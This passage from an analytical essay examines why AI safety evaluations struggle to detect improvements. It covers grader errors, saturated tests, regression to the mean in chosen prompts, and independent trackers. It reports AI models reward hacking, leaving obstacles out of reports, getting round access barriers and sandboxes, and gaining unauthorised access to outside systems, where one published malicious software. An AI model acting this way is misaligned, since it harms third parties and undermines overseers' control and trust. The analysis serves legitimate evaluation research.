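The grader's errors have little effect on the result for the weakly tuned model in the first row. In the last row, almost three quarters of the flagged replies are safe, and the technique cannot reduce their number. Because of these false positives, the measured rate would be 1% even if the model never gave a harmful output. The errors also make the gain harder to detect, raising the number of prompts needed per model from 11,700 to about 62,000.

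When harmful outputs are this rare, a small difference in the grader's error rate on the two models can look like a gain. If the true rate stayed at 0.4% but the grader wrongly flagged 0.8% of the trained model's safe replies instead of 1%, the measured rate would fall by 15%, slightly more than if the true rate had halved.

OpenAI raised this possibility in the GPT-5.5 system card. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in this category, possibly at different rates for the two models. It offered this explanation only for this category and promised to investigate. In his review of the card, *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the explanation possible but argued that a developer should assume the worst until it has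 checked.

In another case, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so its failure rate seemed to have more than doubled. OpenAI did check this result and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations.

Graders can disagree by far more than a few percent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, ran 19 attacks on an undefended Vicuna-7B and scored the results with 19 graders. One specialised classifier put the GCG attack's success rate at 10%, while the classifier LlamaGuard-3 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 both put it at 91%. The lowest score was 0%, from a grader that looks for stock phrases at the start of a reply, and the highest was 95%, from another classifier. Capable chat models also disagreed, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 46%, GPT-5 at 56% and GPT-4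 at 88%. A defence that blocked GCG completely would therefore show a gain of 10 points under one grader and 91 under another.

All the graders put the AutoDAN attack's success rate between 49% and 51%, but they disagreed about the PAIR attack. The paper's own grader, in which several AI agents debate each reply, put PAIR's success rate at 2%, while most of the others put it above 90%. The paper presents its grader as a step towards an objective standard, but without human judgements of the same replies, the results can't show which graders were right.

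In principle, researchers can correct a measured rate by subtracting the false positives and scaling up for the missed cases. In the example with a true rate of 0.4%, the correction is (1.36 − 1) / (0.9 − 0.01), which gives 0.4%. But if they had estimated the false-positive rate at 1.2% instead of 1%, the corrected figure would be under 0.2%, an error as large as the gain they were trying to measure. To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.2 points, people would have to read about 9,500 safe replies.

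Having people read only the replies that the grader flags is much cheaper. With about 13,000 prompts per model, they would read roughly 330 replies for both models together. If they judged those replies correctly, the measured rates would be 0.36% and 0.18%, and the measured reduction would again be 50%. The readers shouldn't know which model wrote each reply, and they should also check a sample of unflagged replies, in case the grader misses more harmful outputs from one model than from the other.

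## Do harder tests restore the missing signal?

Researchers need far fewer prompts to detect a gain when the starting failure rate is high, so using a harder test takes much less effort than using a bigger one. Developers have mostly chosen harder tests when the old ones saturated. The harder tests do separate models again, but developers often build them from prompts that an earlier model failed, which can make the next model look better than it is.

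### Replacing saturated tests

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with results on both its saturated standard set and the replacement, Production Benchmarks, in which most conversations have several turns. On the standard set, OpenAI attributed the small differences between gpt-5-thinking and o3 to noise. The harder set gave clearer results for gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, which was significantly better than GPT-4o on two kinds of illicit request and significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual-exploitation failures and judged them to be of low severity. On threatening hate, OpenAI noted that o4-mini scored about as badly, at 0.724, a failure rate of 27.6%.

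OpenAI's old jailbreak test had the same problem as the standard set. gpt-5-thinking scored between 0.995 and 0.999 on the test's four categories, so a later model could improve by at most half a percentage point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaced this test with one in which the attacker adapts over several turns. GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better on the new test than GPT-5.1 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better still. Anthropic also added harder tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

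The replacements can saturate quickly too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI had introduced new automated tests with GPT-5.6, the previous generation, and Astra already scores 99.99% on one that checks whether a user can override higher-priority instructions.

Other tests in the same card still leave room to show improvement. The table compares failure rates for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so lower is better.

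| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | 5 points | 100% |
| Trying to get round warnings and access barriers | 64% | 19% | 45 points | 70% |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.8% | 0.2% | 3.6 points | 94% |
| Prompt injection, Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 18.5 points | 69% |
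| Harmful side effects in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points | 82% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, collected the attacks in the fourth row from public contests. The gain there is five times as large in percentage points as on OpenAI's own attacks, partly because the two tests count failures differently. OpenAI's figures are averages per attack, while Gray Swan's are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If every scenario were equally hard and every attempt independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. This conversion is rough because real scenarios vary in difficulty, but it suggests that much of the extra room for improvement comes from letting the attacker try again. Real attackers can also try again, so the higher figures may be more realistic.

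In the workplace test, the comparator affects the gain even though the test is hard. It gives the model tasks in email, sales and similar software and records outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions telling the model when to ask the user for approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
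| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Users get the policy by default, so Astra's 15.4-point advantage over Sol without it overstates what they gained from the new model. With the policy, the advantage is 5.0 points. The policy prevents 57% of Sol's failures but only 12% of Astra's. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which probably prevents many of the failures the policy would have caught. The policy lowers Astra's failure rate by only 0.4 points, and readers can't tell whether that is more than noise without knowing the number of runs.

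OpenAI's tests of its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could evidently still detect a change for the worse. According to passages of the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted what the model refuses.

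The card also reports more signs that the model recognises when someone is testing it. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes that similar scores mean safety is losing ground. He may be right, but the scores alone can't show how much this awareness improved them.

### Near-zero harm on which test?

Grok 4.20 has a violation rate of 0.00 on plain harmful requests and 0.30 on a test in which it acts as an agent, according to xAI's model card. A safety technique applied to this model could not improve the first score, but it could lower the second by up to 30 percentage points.

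Tests of very similar behaviour can give different results. In the first row of the Astra table, a second model refuses to let Astra run a command and tells it not to try anything similar. Astra never tried to get round the refusal. In the second row, the obstacle is part of the software Astra is using, such as an access error, and Astra tried to get round it in 19% of runs. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished, and both measure whether the model accepts a restriction on its work. A company that ran only the first test would conclude that its model needed no more training on restrictions.

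In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model extremely difficult hacking tasks and plants an easier target that is out of bounds. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involves only two kinds of planted target in one unusual setting.

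Hard prompts are also a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use, where OpenAI estimated a harassment violation rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and a similar rate for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that error rates on the Production Benchmarks don't represent average traffic, because it built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. Choosing prompts this way can also bias comparisons between models.

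### Choosing prompts that a model has already failed

Suppose a company has 1,000 prompts. Its model fails half the time on 100 of them and 2% of the time on the other 900. A single run will produce about 50 failures from the hard group and 18 from the easy one. If the company makes those 68 prompts its new test and runs the same model again, the model will fail on only about 25 of them, or 37%.

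The model hasn't changed, yet its failure rate on these prompts has fallen from 100% to 37%. Many of the prompts are in the set partly because the model happened to fail on them the first time, and it is unlikely to fail on all of them again. This is regression to the mean. The next table adds a second model, trained with a technique that halves the failure rate on every prompt.

| Model tested on the 68 prompts | Failure rate | Reduction from the first run | Reduction from a fresh run of the old model |
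|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, run again | 37% | 63% | – |
| Old model plus the technique | 19% | 81% | 50% |

The company can avoid this error by running the old model again on the chosen prompts and using the new result as the baseline. It would then correctly measure the technique's reduction as 50%. Choosing only prompts that the model failed twice would give a better set of hard prompts, with about 25 in total and nearly all from the hard group. But the unchanged model would still fail only 49% of them on a third run, so the company would still need a fresh baseline.

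A fresh run doesn't remove a second bias, which arises because the test consists of the old model's weak points. The old model fails 6.8% of the full 1,000 prompts. A new model could also fail 6.8% of them, but on prompts unrelated to the old model's weaknesses. On the 68 chosen prompts, the new model will then fail about 6.8% of the time and the old one 37%, so the new model will look safer even though the two are equally safe on the full set.

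To avoid this, the company could use a third model, outside the comparison, to choose the prompts. OpenAI does something like this in its test for gender stereotypes, which uses more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini's answers were often biased. The GPT-5.4 card uses this test to compare three later models, none of which was used to choose the prompts. A third model helps less if it shares more weaknesses with one of the compared models than with the other. The company could also take equal numbers of failures from the old model and the new one.

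In its cards, OpenAI gives results for the latest versions of its older models and warns that these can differ from the figures published at launch. This suggests that it reruns the older models, which would deal with the first bias. The second is harder to rule out. For Astra's fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI told automated attackers to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, and it says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Astra's lead on this set reflects both any real improvement and the disadvantage that OpenAI built into the test for the older models.

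Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps test whether Astra only learned to resist the attacker it trained against. But both attackers were trying to defeat earlier models, so the comparison with Sol is still biased in Astra's favour. OpenAI's multi-turn test is less biased because its attackers respond to whichever model they face. Astra improved on that test too, and OpenAI says those attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

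The GPT-5.4 card has a weaker version of this check. Its prompt-injection tests came from the same data that OpenAI used to train the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that these tests can't measure how well the model would resist new attacks.

### Why scores from different cards don't form a series

Each replacement makes it harder to measure progress over several years. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should not generally compare scores in a new card with those in old ones. It also updates the comparison models after launch. If a model scored 0.95 in one card and 0.90 in the next, the reason could be harder prompts, a stricter grader or a different version of the model.

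Test settings can differ too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company ran that release's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. Several alignment results in the Astra card are for maximum reasoning effort. Neither choice is wrong, but putting both sets of results on one graph would compare different conditions.

Developers sometimes have to replace a test because they no longer trust its results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company was concerned about contamination (a model seeing test material during training), so it built another version from 20 more recently disclosed security flaws. Contamination could also affect a public safety test, and a perfect score might then mean only that the model had learned to answer those particular prompts.

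The simplest way to connect an old test with a new one is to run the same models on both, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. A developer can also keep an exact copy of an old model and run it on every new test, so that at least one comparator stays the same. Even with the same models, it would be risky to combine gains from different tests by assuming that a technique has the same relative effect on each. For example, Astra had 94% fewer failures than Sol on one set of prompt injections and 69% fewer on another.

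### Independent measures with more room

A measure other than the failure rate might not have a limit so close to current scores. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July, presents its first ranking, which covers attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimated costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both be jailbroken for much less.

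The cost of breaking a model has no natural upper limit, so a better defence can always raise it. But FAR.AI's testing sets a practical limit, because a model that survives every attack gets only a lower bound on that cost. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both survived every attack, so the ranking can't show which is safer. If a new technique doubled the cost of breaking one of them from $20,000 to $40,000, a test that stopped at $14,000 would not detect the change. This is also a ceiling effect, though a bigger testing budget could raise the ceiling.

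Gray Swan took a broader approach in December 2026 with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 tests. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps full control over what it publishes. But the company also does private testing for AI developers, and it created 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, which also makes AI models. An Nvidia model has the worst published result for prompt injection, which is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence.

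The table shows tracker results reported by news outlets. The prompt-injection figures are the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Test | Lowest failure rates | Highest failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% |

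Most of these figures appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the Kimi figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the five models with the lowest reward-hacking rates, and GPT-6.2 Astra is not among them. The press figures may come from a later version of the results.

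The tracker separates companies' models very well, but it can't show much improvement in the best ones. The worst model listed fails the reward-hacking test more than 60% of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra fails 0.8% of the time, so a technique added to Astra could lower its rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. The test also has only 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs of the same scenarios.

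FAR.AI's ranking and the tracker both compare finished models, so neither can show what a particular technique contributed. A developer who wants to measure that needs a test its own model still fails, which isn't necessarily the one with the widest spread in scores between companies.

### Failures that pre-release tests missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

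Anthropic tested these models' alignment before release and says it found no sign of misalignment this severe, though it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour. But it had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting clues about whether the environment was real. The earlier results may have been accurate for the situations they covered, but they couldn't establish how badly the model might behave in situations the tests left out.

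The incidents don't show that similar failures lie behind every clean score. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But the search started by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed many other kinds of failure.

Anthropic then wrote new test scenarios based on the incidents and ran its production models through them. The first is a hacking exercise with no solution within the rules. The second tests whether a model tries to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are the percentage of runs in which each model did something seriously wrong.

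| Model | Hacking exercise | Breaking out of the sandbox | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in a third of runs of the hacking exercise, though the last two columns alone would suggest it had no failures left to prevent. The Hugging Face scenario can't separate any of these models, and neither can the blackmail test, on which newer Claude models score zero. Anthropic had some evidence that the Hugging Face scenario works, because a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The zeros are therefore more informative than zeros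 on a test that no model had ever failed.

The high figures need as much care as the zeros, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did serious harm, the model had said it believed, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is also wary of using these results to rank its models precisely.

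The analysis also describes a decision Anthropic made using tests that were too weak to detect what a technique was adding. While developing Mythos 5, the company trained one version with some early alignment exercises, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for admitting it can't complete them, and another version without these exercises. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it.

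Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it went back to a point midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued the training with a larger set of alignment exercises. It then scored the resulting model on a new test of biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. On a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better, the model trained with the extra exercises averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

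This is good evidence that alignment exercises can still improve a heavily trained production model, but it doesn't show how much the omitted exercises would have helped. The later set of exercises was larger and more varied, and the two original versions also differed in another part of their training. Anthropic had chosen the test scenarios because they drew biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models, which may have made Mythos 5 look worse. When Anthropic chose which version to release, it had only the older tests, which couldn't distinguish a real loss of safety from noise.
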